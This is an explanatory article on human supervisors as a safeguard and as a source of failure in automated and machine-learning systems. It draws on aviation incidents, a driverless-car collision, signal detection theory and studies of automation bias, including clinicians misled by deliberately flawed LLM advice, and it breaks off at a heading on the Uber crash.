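# The human supervisor of automated systems as a safeguard and a source of failure

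## What a human supervisor does in an automated system

A human supervisor monitors an automated system, approves its actions, advises it or takes over from it, either on the spot or remotely. Supervisors sit in test cars and airliners, read scans in hospitals, and monitor chemical plants and power stations from control desks. Some of the systems they supervise now contain a machine-learning (ML) component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Laws and safety plans commonly count the supervisor as a safeguard, but a supervisor can also fail, and some of the resulting accidents would not happen if nobody were supervising.

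*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses an ML tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans to illustrate human oversight. Suppose a hospital runs such a tool. One morning it labels a scan with a small bleed as normal, but the radiologist checks the scan herself, finds the bleed and calls the patient back. That afternoon the tool correctly flags a bleed in another patient, but the same radiologist mistakes it for a blemish in the image and sends the patient home untreated.

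Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that measure, the radiologist reduced the risk in the morning but added to it in the afternoon. The question for any automated system is when adding a supervisor lowers the total risk, counting both effects.

### Hazards, demands and layers of protection

Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of damage, and risk as the combination of the probability of that damage and its severity. (Both definitions appear in Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*, which takes the first from IEC 61511, a safety standard for the process industries.) A demand is one occasion on which the system, or something protecting it, has to respond correctly. Every scan, for example, is a demand on the radiologist. For safety-related control systems, *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety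 Executive, sets the boundary between low-demand and high-demand operation at one demand a year. A person supervising a car in city traffic faces far more demands than that, while an operator whose only task is to shut a plant down when everything else has failed may face fewer and so get little practice.

A safe state is a condition in which the hazard can no longer cause harm, and it differs between applications. For a car, it is often a stop at the roadside. A door with face recognition can stay shut when the match is doubtful, an example from *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). An airliner at cruising altitude has no comparable safe state within reach, so its crew must keep flying while they work out what is wrong.

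A layer of protection is anything that prevents an accident, interrupts it or limits the damage, such as a relief valve or an alarm with someone to answer it. Defence in depth means having several layers, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. *What is the Defence-in-Depth?*, from the Australian radiation regulator ARPANSA, calls for "diverse" layers. Diversity matters because two layers that tend to fail in the same situations (engineers call this dependence) may protect little better than one. Gaube and colleagues treat human oversight as a separate safety layer within a larger system that must deal with the risks no overseer can address.

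### Why machine-learning components get a human backup

Engineers of conventional safety software start from a specification of what the system should do on every input, then show that the program does it. Nobody can write such a specification for "find the people in this picture". Adelard points out that if someone could, the developers could probably program the rule directly, without machine learning. In practice the training data serve as the specification, and they always leave gaps. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, explains that no one can collect every camera image in combination with every laser scan. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that the component behaves smoothly between its training examples.

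Automated systems often fail where people would not expect them to. Adelard describes defects far from the borderline cases a tester would think to try, and the National Academies describe a classifier that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background.

Engineers often cannot rely on a second, simpler program to check the ML component. A conventional program that could recognise the right output on every input would make the component unnecessary, and engineers would install that program instead. Some answers, however, are much easier to check than to find. Engineers can run an ML-generated design through an ordinary simulation, for example, and discard it if it fails. In other systems every possible output is harmless, such as when a mechanical stop keeps a valve from opening too far. A supervisor may add little to safety in either case. But for recognising a pedestrian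 or reading a scan, the available judge is usually someone who can do the task unaided.

### What automatic monitors can do

Automatic monitors are still useful, although they can't be relied on to recognise a correct answer. Adelard groups them by whether they monitor the component's surroundings, its internal state or its outputs.

An environment monitor checks whether the component is working in the conditions for which its developers designed it, its "operational design domain". The National Academies imagine a car that drives itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway. Fog is harder to check for, because the fog detector may also be an ML component that makes errors. Detectors of unfamiliar objects can also fail, because a network learns only the features that its training task requires, and a new kind of object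 that differs in other features can look familiar to it. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by narrowing the domain to one that simple sensors can verify, or by changing the surroundings, for instance by installing lamps.

A health monitor checks for signs that the component is uncertain or facing a situation it can't handle reliably. It usually relies on a confidence value. Developers either train the model to produce this value along with its answer or measure how much the answer changes when the input changes slightly. Both methods depend on the component whose reliability is in doubt, and Adelard warns against reading the value as a probability.

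A behaviour monitor keeps the system's outputs within limits that engineers have shown to be safe. Examples are a geofence that keeps a vehicle inside a site and an interlock on the valves of a cooling system. Tight limits make the system less useful, and in the extreme case a vehicle that never moves is safe but useless. A monitor also cannot catch a wrong output that falls within the limits, so a geofenced truck can still hit someone inside the fence.

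When a monitor trips, either the system goes to a safe state by itself, if it has one, or control passes elsewhere. A conventional duplicate might take over from a conventional controller. But no conventional duplicate can do a task that only ML can perform, so Adelard expects the person who has been monitoring the system to take over.

The supervisor cannot rely on the system to hand over control when necessary. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists the belief that systems do this automatically in unusual situations among the common false assumptions about automation. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may continue if its designers gave it no way to defer to a person. The supervisor therefore has to respond when the system requests help and also find errors that trigger no alarm. Gaube and colleagues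 call these tasks handover and error detection. They add a more demanding task, synergy, in which the supervisor overrules the machine when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, well enough that the two together outperform either alone.

### In command, in the loop, on the loop

Three labels for the supervisor's degree of control are widely used, but in conflicting versions. Adelard credits them to the EU's AI Act, but the Act's provision on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) does not contain them. They go back at least to April 2019, when an expert group named them in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission defined them the same day in a footnote to *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

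| Level | European Commission | Adelard |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-command | A person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider effects, and decide when, how and whether to use it | The system acts only on request, and only on specified tasks |
| Human-in-the-loop | A person intervenes in every decision cycle | A person mediates all decisions, or the key ones |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation | A person supervises and intervenes when necessary |

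The Commission remarked that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. Adelard, whose wording is looser, considers in-the-loop control the most realistic level for nuclear uses. It would reserve in-command control for more critical applications, or for a trial period before a system gets more autonomy. It also doubts that in-the-loop control suits systems that make decisions very fast or in great volume.

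Adelard's versions are more useful for safety analysis because they describe what happens on a single demand. A radiologist who must sign off every scan is in the loop. Nothing happens until she acts, so her inattention causes delay. A safety driver in a self-driving car is on the loop, and if he is inattentive, the car drives on and the error goes uncorrected. Adelard expects oversight of still more autonomous systems to shrink to periodic checks and reading logs. Gaube and colleagues count such work as "systemic" rather than real-time oversight. It can improve the next version of the system, but it comes too late to correct the output under review.

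### Notice, diagnose, decide, act

Adelard divides the handling of an error into a series of steps. The operator first suspects that something may be wrong (problem detection) and then becomes sure of it (error detection). Investigation and explanation locate the error and its cause. Error control stops the harm, and error correction changes the system so that the same error does not recur. Between these steps are "indication" steps, in which whoever has noticed the problem tells someone who can act. A supervisor with three seconds to respond does not go through the whole series, and developers do the correction afterwards.

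Researchers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the psychology of plant operators and arrived at a simpler division: detecting and noticing, understanding, decision-making, action and teamwork. Leaving teamwork aside, the four steps of supervision on a single demand are to notice, diagnose, decide and act. Adelard's sequence has no separate step for deciding, which is a weakness because a supervisor's authority matters most in that step.

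To notice an error, a supervisor needs some view of the world other than the machine's output. The radiologist can look at the scan itself, and the safety driver can look through the windscreen. Someone who sees only the machine's outputs can pick out only the implausible ones, and Adelard stresses that some wrong outputs look entirely reasonable. The supervisor also needs permission to raise doubts that turn out to be groundless, a modest form of authority that is easy to neglect.

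Diagnosis is working out what the unusual sign means. NRC says it ranges from effortless recognition to deliberately trying to fit several pieces of information together. It can be especially hard with ML, because a component may reach its goal in an unexpected way, and its early steps can look like a malfunction even when they are sound. The supervisor needs to know the system's current state, its limits and any recent changes, and needs access to its logs and data and time to question them. The EDPS also wants the system to display confidence scores and a rationale for each decision. This is hard to reconcile with Adelard's view that operators should not rely on confidence values and that current AI cannot meaningfully explain its outputs. Even if a low score may justify investigating further, a high score is a poor reason to stop.

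The supervisor decides whether to leave the output alone, correct it, stop the system or take over. To do so, the supervisor must know roughly where each option leads and how much time is left, and must have the right to overrule the machine. Article 14 requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. A formal right may not be enough. The EDPS observes that operators hold back because they fear the consequences for themselves if the machine later proves correct. Adelard notes that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for errors that are not always easy to identify.

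To act, a supervisor needs working controls, enough time to use them, and feedback that the command has taken effect. The stop function in Article 14 must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The qualification is necessary because a car that stops abruptly in the fast lane creates a new hazard. Adelard gives the example of a safety driver, who must recognise that the car is driving unsafely and intervene early enough to stop it or steer clear.

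### Counting what a supervisor saves and spoils

Three probabilities describe the result. The machine failure probability, *q*, is the chance, per demand, that the machine's output would be hazardous if nobody corrected it. The miss probability, *m*, is the chance that the supervisor fails to correct the machine, given that it is wrong. A breakdown at any of the four steps causes a miss. The wrongful-intervention probability, *w*, is the chance that the supervisor turns a safe output into a hazardous one, given that the machine is right. An ML component does not fail at random, since a fixed model generally gives the same output for the same input. But nobody can predict which inputs it will get wrong, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat its failures as random, which allows engineers to use *q*.

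Take 10,000 scans, with invented figures. The tool is dangerously wrong on 200 of them, so *q* is 2%. The radiologist misses 50 of those 200, which makes *m* 25%. Of the 9,800 scans that the tool reads correctly she spoils 49, a *w* of 0.5%. Patients face 99 dangerous readings with her and 200 without her, and she has cut the number by half. (The count treats all the errors as equally grave. A full risk assessment, such as the process that Adelard sets out, would also have to consider their severity.)

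If the hospital buys a better tool that is wrong on only 50 scans in 10,000, and the radiologist's *m* and *w* stay the same, she misses 12 or 13 of the tool's errors and wrongly overrides about 50 of its correct readings. The result is about 62 dangerous readings, compared with 50 if the tool worked alone.

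## How supervisors catch failures that machines miss

Even with the better tool, the radiologist catches about 37 of its 50 dangerous errors. A second copy of the tool would catch none of them, because it learned from the same data and would misread the same scans. Airliners carry spare sensors and computers in case a part breaks, but duplicates don't help when an intact machine's rules or training lead it to a wrong answer. To catch that kind of error, a checker needs other information, or a different way of reading the same information, and the power to act on it.

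### What a person adds

Some of the other information comes through the senses. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots for NASA in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), asking each to describe an unplanned event from routine flying. The pilots described noticing a change in the feel of the controls, following radio calls meant for other aircraft, and listening for stress or inexperience in another crew's voice, which an autopilot has no input to detect.

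Supervisors also get information from documents and training. Pilots often have to fly a holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped route for aircraft waiting to land, and the aircraft's navigation computer stores these patterns in a database. Some of the stored patterns are wrong, and a second computer loaded with the same database would have the same errors. Pilots are expected to check the patterns against other sources, according to the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which a joint working group of regulators, industry and researchers wrote for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

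People may also recognise things that the machine's training data did not cover. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) argue that drivers fail mostly because they are tired or distracted, whereas a self-driving car can fail to detect an unusual object that any alert driver would see as a hazard. They attribute this difference to how each recognises things: a person draws on a lifetime of experience without knowing which cues matter, while the machine compares a limited set of features with earlier examples. The bear detector that relied on snow would fit their account, because a person can recognise a bear without snow. But they offer no measurements, they expect machine recognition to improve, and their comparison assumes an attentive driver.

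A person can improvise when no procedure fits. In 2009 US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after it flew into a flock of birds, and the captain landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. Accident investigators concluded that the river gave a better chance of survival than trying to reach an airport. The aircraft's automatic protection against flying too slowly also helped. The PARC/CAST working group cites the captain's actions as an example of pilots managing unexpected risk, and the automatic protection as an example of how automation contributes to safety.

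A supervisor can also stop things. An automatic monitor can do so too, but only under conditions that someone specified in advance, whereas a person can stop on a suspicion. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), describes "high-reliability organizations", which run dangerous systems with very few errors. Anyone in them may raise an alarm and halt operations. They cultivate several explanations for any odd event, and their teams rehearse surprises by recombining familiar procedures in new ways. (The researchers who studied these organisations believe that such habits explain the low error rates, which is weaker than having measured the effect of each one.)

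A supervisor's authority to overrule a machine is of little use without time to exercise it. Dietterich gives the example of the South Wales police, who used face recognition at 15 public events. The system found 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so more than nine alarms in ten were wrong. Dietterich thinks a careful organisation could cope by having people check every alarm, but an officer whose body camera raises the same alarm while he confronts someone he believes to be armed has no time to check it.

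### Multiplying independent layers

How much a supervisor could be worth is easiest to see in a small calculation. Suppose that a machine fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An automatic monitor misses one failure in ten, which leaves 0.01 a year. A supervisor then misses one in ten of those:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 accidents a year

That is one accident in a thousand years, on average. In general, the accident frequency is the machine's failure frequency multiplied by each layer's probability of missing a failure. By this calculation, a supervisor who overlooks one failure in ten reduces accidents tenfold. Making the machine itself ten times more reliable might be far harder.

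The "one in ten" has to be the supervisor's probability of missing failures that have already slipped past the monitor, and these may be harder to spot than the rest. If the supervisor misses half of them, the result is 0.005 accidents a year, five times as many. If the third layer is instead a second copy of the machine, which repeats every error, the frequency stays at 0.01. Simple multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently, an assumption to be tested later against cases where human and machine fail together. The calculation also includes the benefit of a supervisor but not the harm from wrongful interventions (*w*).

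### What airline crews deal with on ordinary flights

The PARC/CAST working group had unusually good data on how often failures occur. Trained observers had sat in on 9,155 normal flights around the world. The group compared their records with investigators' reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, and with 734 reports filed by pilots and air traffic staff. It also interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

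The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of the normal flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had first planned it and entered it into the flight computer, so most of the job is adapting. The group defines a "threat" as anything that can make a flight more complex and potentially reduce its safety margin. The 20% figure therefore means that crews had a malfunction to manage on one flight in five, not that they saved one flight in five from a crash. Holbrook and colleagues restate the figure as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", which goes a little further than the observers' category.

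Malfunctions were also a factor in more than half of the 20 major incidents, compared with 15% of the 26 accidents. The working group interprets the incidents as cases in which pilots contained the problem. This is plausible, especially for failures that the designers had not anticipated and for which the crew had no checklist. But the comparison is weak evidence of the crews' skill, because an incident is by definition an event that did not become an accident, and 15% of 26 is only about four accidents.

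The group also found that the aviation system is designed to rely on pilots to reduce risk, which may be its most important finding for anyone thinking of removing the pilot. Regulators sometimes approve less precise or less dependable equipment on the assumption that the crew will compensate. For instance, a crew may confirm the aircraft's position on a map at the start of the take-off roll, in place of an automatic update. If an airline removed the pilot and changed nothing else, it would lose a layer of protection that regulators had counted on when they approved the equipment.

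### Qantas flight 72

An incident on 7 October 2008 shows what a crew can and cannot do when the flight computers are wrong. An Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. This account comes from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011).

The aircraft had three units that supplied speed, altitude and other flight data. One began sending brief, wildly wrong values, which its built-in tests did not flag. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took manual control. Warnings sounded that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was about to stall, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The captain saw the speed and altitude jumping about on his own display, while the other pilot's display and the standby instruments were steady. Nothing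 else suggested a stall or excessive speed, so he flew by the steady instruments.

He had worked out which display to distrust, but none of the warnings indicated a problem with the flight controls. Two minutes after the trouble began, the flight computers pushed the aircraft's nose down.

They did so because of a gap in their rules. The programs were conventional and used no machine learning. The computers compared three measurements of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If one of the two main measurements strayed from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next measurements as valid. This handled almost every kind of error. But when a second false spike was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first had begun, the computers accepted it as valid and acted to prevent a stall that was not happening. The other two data units worked normally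 throughout. A spare flight computer with the same rules and inputs would have responded the same way.

The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. He then brought it back to its assigned altitude after a drop of 690 feet. The dive had thrown almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, twelve of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the computers commanded a second, milder dive, and the captain recovered from that too. He flew by hand for the rest of the flight and landed at Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, about 50 minutes after the first dive.

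The ATSB considers it very unlikely that the design flaw could have destroyed the aircraft, so its findings don't support the claim that the crew saved 315 lives. The nose-down command was already close to the strongest that the protective functions could give, and after two such dives the computers would be expected to switch to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The larger of the two functions involved would not have acted near the ground. The investigators partly credit the crew's prompt action for limiting the loss of altitude to 690 feet, but it is not clear how much further the aircraft would have fallen otherwise.

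A cabin announcement may have mattered as much as the crew's more dramatic work. Sixteen seconds after the first dive began, while the captain was still recovering the aircraft, the second officer told everyone over the loudspeakers to sit down and fasten their seat belts. The flight computers could not have determined that this was now the most useful thing to do. When the second dive came, many people who had been loose in the cabin were presumably strapped in.

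### Replacing the second pilot

The second officer was in the right-hand seat that day because the first officer was on a rest break. Manufacturers have proposed going further by leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concludes that nobody can currently demonstrate that it is.

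The project's researchers drew on literature reviews, interviews with industry, a large survey and two experiments in flight simulators. They assumed one pilot would be away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed. They then went through the crew's tasks to see what would replace the absent pilot.

Many of the gaps Rutten and colleagues found involve supervising the other pilot. In a simulation study they cite, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become incapacitated. A pilot can also ask a question if something seems off. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as accurate, and software that looks for illogical commands has nothing to examine during long stretches of cruise when the pilot need not touch anything. The researchers also found no technical substitute for cross-checking, in which each pilot checks what the other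 does. A pilot flying alone would have to check their own work, and someone who has misunderstood a situation is poorly placed to notice the mistake.

Waking the sleeping colleague is an imperfect remedy. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. The project's simulator test did not find that grogginess harmed the crew's performance, although few people took part. The crews reported difficulty working as a team again when an emergency cut the rest short.

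"Cannot be demonstrated" is a narrower conclusion than "is less safe". Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well the systems planned for a lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details. The result also applies only to reduced crews in cruise. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) took a first look at the risks of flying the whole trip with one pilot.

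EASA took the findings as a reason to wait. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (June 2025) reported that the agency wanted more research and new technology before it could recommend moving forward with single-pilot airliners. The international pilots' federation IFALPA has since cited the study in a paper to the assembly of the UN's civil aviation organisation. IFALPA argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety, which goes well beyond what the researchers found. Pilots have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but there are real gaps in the evidence.

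### A remote assistant after a collision

A supervisor may also be useful after an accident. On 23 January 2026 an empty driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and was crossing quickly between the stopped vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and braked before it hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. An employee in Novi, Michigan, then called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the street, where it stayed until the police came. These details are from the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

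The employee was providing remote assistance, in which a person at a distance advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself. Waymo's system is meant to handle failures without a human driver, so the employee was not a safeguard against the collision. The employee helped afterwards, when nobody was in the car to call an ambulance or decide where the car should wait. Such help reduces the severity of accidents but not their number. Here it may have made little difference to the girl, who did not need medical transport. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause, so it would be premature to count the collision as a machine failure that a supervisor missed.

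### Counting rescues

Investigators study airline accidents in great detail, but hardly anyone files a report when a pilot notices a wrong number and corrects it. The PARC/CAST working group found very few sources of data on pilots' successes. One reason, Holbrook and colleagues learned, is that the people they interviewed regard dealing with everyday disturbances as simply doing their job.

This distorts the argument about whether people make a system safer. Analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and advocates of full automation use that figure as a reason to remove the pilot. But the figure leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. An industry could have ten accidents a year, eight of them involving a pilot's error, while its pilots prevent hundreds of others. Holbrook and colleagues therefore consider any safety estimate for an autonomous system incomplete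 if nobody knows how the people it replaces contributed to safety.

Supervisors sometimes intervene when no accident would have followed, as data on landings suggest. Airlines call an approach "unstabilised" when, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before touchdown, and the cautious response is to break off and climb away. In the observed flights that the working group examined, 87% of unstabilised approaches ended in a landing within all the normal limits, and another 10% in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly long. Crews broke off the remaining 3%. These may have been the worst cases, but it is unlikely that all of them would have crashed. Breaking off also carried some risk, since 98% of the manoeuvres to break off a landing exceeded some limit.

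To judge whether a supervisor's intervention prevented a failure, engineers can use simulation to estimate what would have happened without it. When a test driver takes over from a self-driving car, for example, engineers can reconstruct the scene from the car's recordings, remove the driver's action and let the driving software continue for a few more seconds. They repeat the simulation many times with small changes in how other road users move, since no one knows exactly what they would have done. The share of runs that end in a collision is the estimated probability that the driver prevented one.

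Suppose a company simulates what its cars would have done without the driver in each of 200 takeovers. The simulated car never hits anything in 180 of them, always does in ten, and does in half of the runs in the other ten. The drivers therefore prevented about 10 + 5 = 15 collisions. If they also failed to prevent five, they missed five out of 20, so their miss probability *m* is 25%. If the company had counted all 200 takeovers as prevented collisions, it would have calculated *m* as five out of 205, or about 2%, roughly a tenth of the correct figure. The company can also use the simulations to find takeovers that caused trouble where the car alone would have been fine, and those count toward *w*.

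The estimate can only be as accurate as the simulation. If a simulated cyclist keeps to her recorded path whatever the car does, she will ride into a car that a real cyclist would have avoided, and the driver will be credited with preventing a crash that would not have happened. If she is more alert than a real cyclist, the count will leave out crashes that the driver did prevent. The same method could be used on Qantas 72. Airbus's simulations confirmed that the recorded data spikes could produce the elevator movements seen in the dives, and simulating the flight without the captain's pull on the sidestick would help to show how much height he saved.

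Replays will still miss cases where supervisors act before anything needs correcting. Holbrook and colleagues found one such case in recorded flight data, where the crew had reset the speed early and so avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet. Few companies would log that as an intervention. The data included the crew's actions but not their reasons, which only the pilots could have explained.

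## Why supervisors miss machine failures

A supervisor must notice an error before they can diagnose or correct it. People often miss errors in plain view that they would recognise if they looked properly. Four mechanisms account for much of this. All four may look like inattention in an accident report, but researchers measure them differently, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Four ways to overlook an error

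Attention tends to decline over a long watch. To measure this vigilance decline, researchers give people a monotonous task with an occasional signal and compare the share of signals they detect early and late in the session. The psychologist Norman Mackworth did this in the 1940s for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines on long patrols. His volunteers watched a clock hand that moved in small, equal steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. In a two-hour session, they missed a larger share of the jumps after the first half-hour than during it.

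Complacency means checking a machine less because it has been working well. Researchers measure it by recording how often people look at the machine's readings, or by counting how many of its failures they catch after it has been reliable for a while. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People caught fewer than half as many of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant as when it varied. The difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task. Complacency therefore seems to depend on a person's other tasks as well as on trust.

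Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong guidance although other evidence contradicts it. Errors of omission are hard to separate from complacency, so the cleanest experiments test for errors of commission by giving people deliberately wrong advice and seeing who follows it.

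Rarity also makes people miss a larger share of targets, even when they aren't tired and no machine is involved. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this with a task that resembled baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% of the same kinds of targets when one image in a hundred did.

### Why the same observer misses more rare errors

The effect of rarity is easier to understand with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. The theory treats a supervisor's impression of an output as a single number, its suspiciousness. Wrong outputs look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two ranges overlap. The supervisor intervenes whenever the suspiciousness exceeds some level, the decision threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

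*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*H* is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor catches, *F* is the share of correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly challenges, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Better perception or information raises a supervisor's *d′*, while greater reluctance to intervene raises the threshold without changing *d′*.

The radiologist from the earlier example caught 75% of her tool's dangerous errors and wrongly changed 0.5% of its correct readings. Her *d′* is therefore 0.67 + 2.58 = 3.25, and her threshold is 2.58 standard deviations above the average for a correct reading.

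When the hospital switches to its better tool, which is wrong on 50 scans in 10,000 instead of 200, the odds against an error rise from 49 to 1 to 199 to 1. A slightly odd-looking scan is now more likely to be just an odd-looking scan, and it makes sense for her to demand stronger evidence before she overrules the tool. If she keeps the same balance between the two kinds of mistake, the theory raises her threshold by the logarithm of the change in the odds, divided by *d′*:

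ln(199 ÷ 49) ÷ 3.25 ≈ 0.43

Her miss probability *m* rises from 25% to 40%. The table also includes an even better tool, which is wrong on only five scans in 10,000.

| Tool's dangerous errors per 10,000 scans | Her miss probability *m* | Errors she misses | Correct readings she spoils | Dangerous readings with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| 50 | 40% | 20 | 13 | 33 |
| 5 | 68% | 3 | 1 | 4 |

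Her eyesight and skill are the same in every row, and she is right to adjust her threshold. With the middle tool, her old threshold would have led to the 62 or so dangerous readings calculated earlier, more than the tool produces alone. But she now contributes much less with each successive tool, cutting dangerous readings by half with the first, a third with the second and only about an eighth with the third.

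In this sense, a supervisor can get worse as the machine improves. An engineer who measures *m* during trials of an early version and applies it to the finished product will underestimate the number of missed errors. For the best tool in the table, using the old *m* of 25% gives an estimate of one missed error in 10,000 scans, but the true number is about three.

People set their thresholds from experience of how often the machine is wrong, not by calculation, and they may adjust too much or too little. When targets are rare, people also stop searching sooner, so they may never look at the part of the image that contains the target. The figures in the table apply only if the supervisor still examines every scan as carefully as before. If she also becomes complacent, her *d′* falls, and it reaches zero if she stops looking at all.

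### Why pairing a person with a reliable aid disappoints

Laboratory studies often find that people trust reliable decision aids too little. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a signal detection task with and without an automated aid, varying the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task. It compared each person's results with the best they could have achieved by combining the aid's advice with their own impression. People always fell short of this ideal, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because they had not increased their reliance on the aid enough.

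A supervisor can rely on a machine too little overall and still miss many of its failures. Someone who cannot tell the machine's good outputs from its bad ones will accept some of the bad and reject some of the good. If the machine is right 95% of the time, rejecting even a small fraction of its good outputs means losing many of them.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes how, in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching, a person paired with a more accurate machine typically does better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. The article suggests this happens because people feel they ought to contribute something, underestimate how good the machine is even after seeing its statistics, and prefer human judgement. The feeling that they ought to contribute may be hard to avoid when a law or an employer has put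 them there specifically to exercise judgement. Asking supervisors to trust the machine more would lead them to reject fewer of its correct outputs but accept more of its errors. To reduce both kinds of mistake, they need to be better at telling which outputs are wrong.

### Following wrong advice

Some of the clearest measurements of automation bias come from recent studies of doctors using large language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult sound recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians offered flawed advice scored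 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Nobody had to look at the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

That trial compares two groups, so it can't show who gave up a correct answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) can, because its 46 physicians answered dermatology questions both before and after seeing the machine's answer. The system searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cited what it found. It raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But on 48 occasions the physician was right at first and the system was wrong, and on 17 of them (35%) the physician abandoned the correct answer.

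In nearly all of those reversals, the physician thought a cited source supported the wrong answer. Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support the wrong one. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so the citations may not have caused the reversals. A wrong answer that is plausible for other reasons might both persuade a physician and make the citations seem relevant. Still, most supervisors treat a reference as a reason to check less, and here references were least useful when the system was wrong.

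A pathology experiment seems to have found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with the advice, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, and the wrong changes amount to an automation bias rate of about 7% of all assessments. Stein reports similar rates, from 6% to 11%, across controlled studies of clinical decision support.

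The 7% and 35% figures differ partly because they have different denominators. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The 35% is a share of only the cases in which the machine was wrong and the physician was initially right, so it is much closer to what *m* measures. A safety engineer who used 7% as the miss probability could therefore underestimate the danger several-fold.

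Time pressure did not make the pathology experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did. Experience helps people resist wrong advice but does not fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

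In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied people who supervised a simulated process with an automated aid and found three reasons they followed its bad advice. Some did not check all the information they needed. Others checked it, saw that it contradicted the aid and discounted it. Others looked at the contradictory readings but did not take them in. Only the first group would look careless to an observer, so a log showing that the supervisor opened the right screen is weak evidence that the supervisor checked the output.

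People are also poor judges of how they will behave. Stein describes simulator studies in which pilots said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but shut one down when the alert came.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

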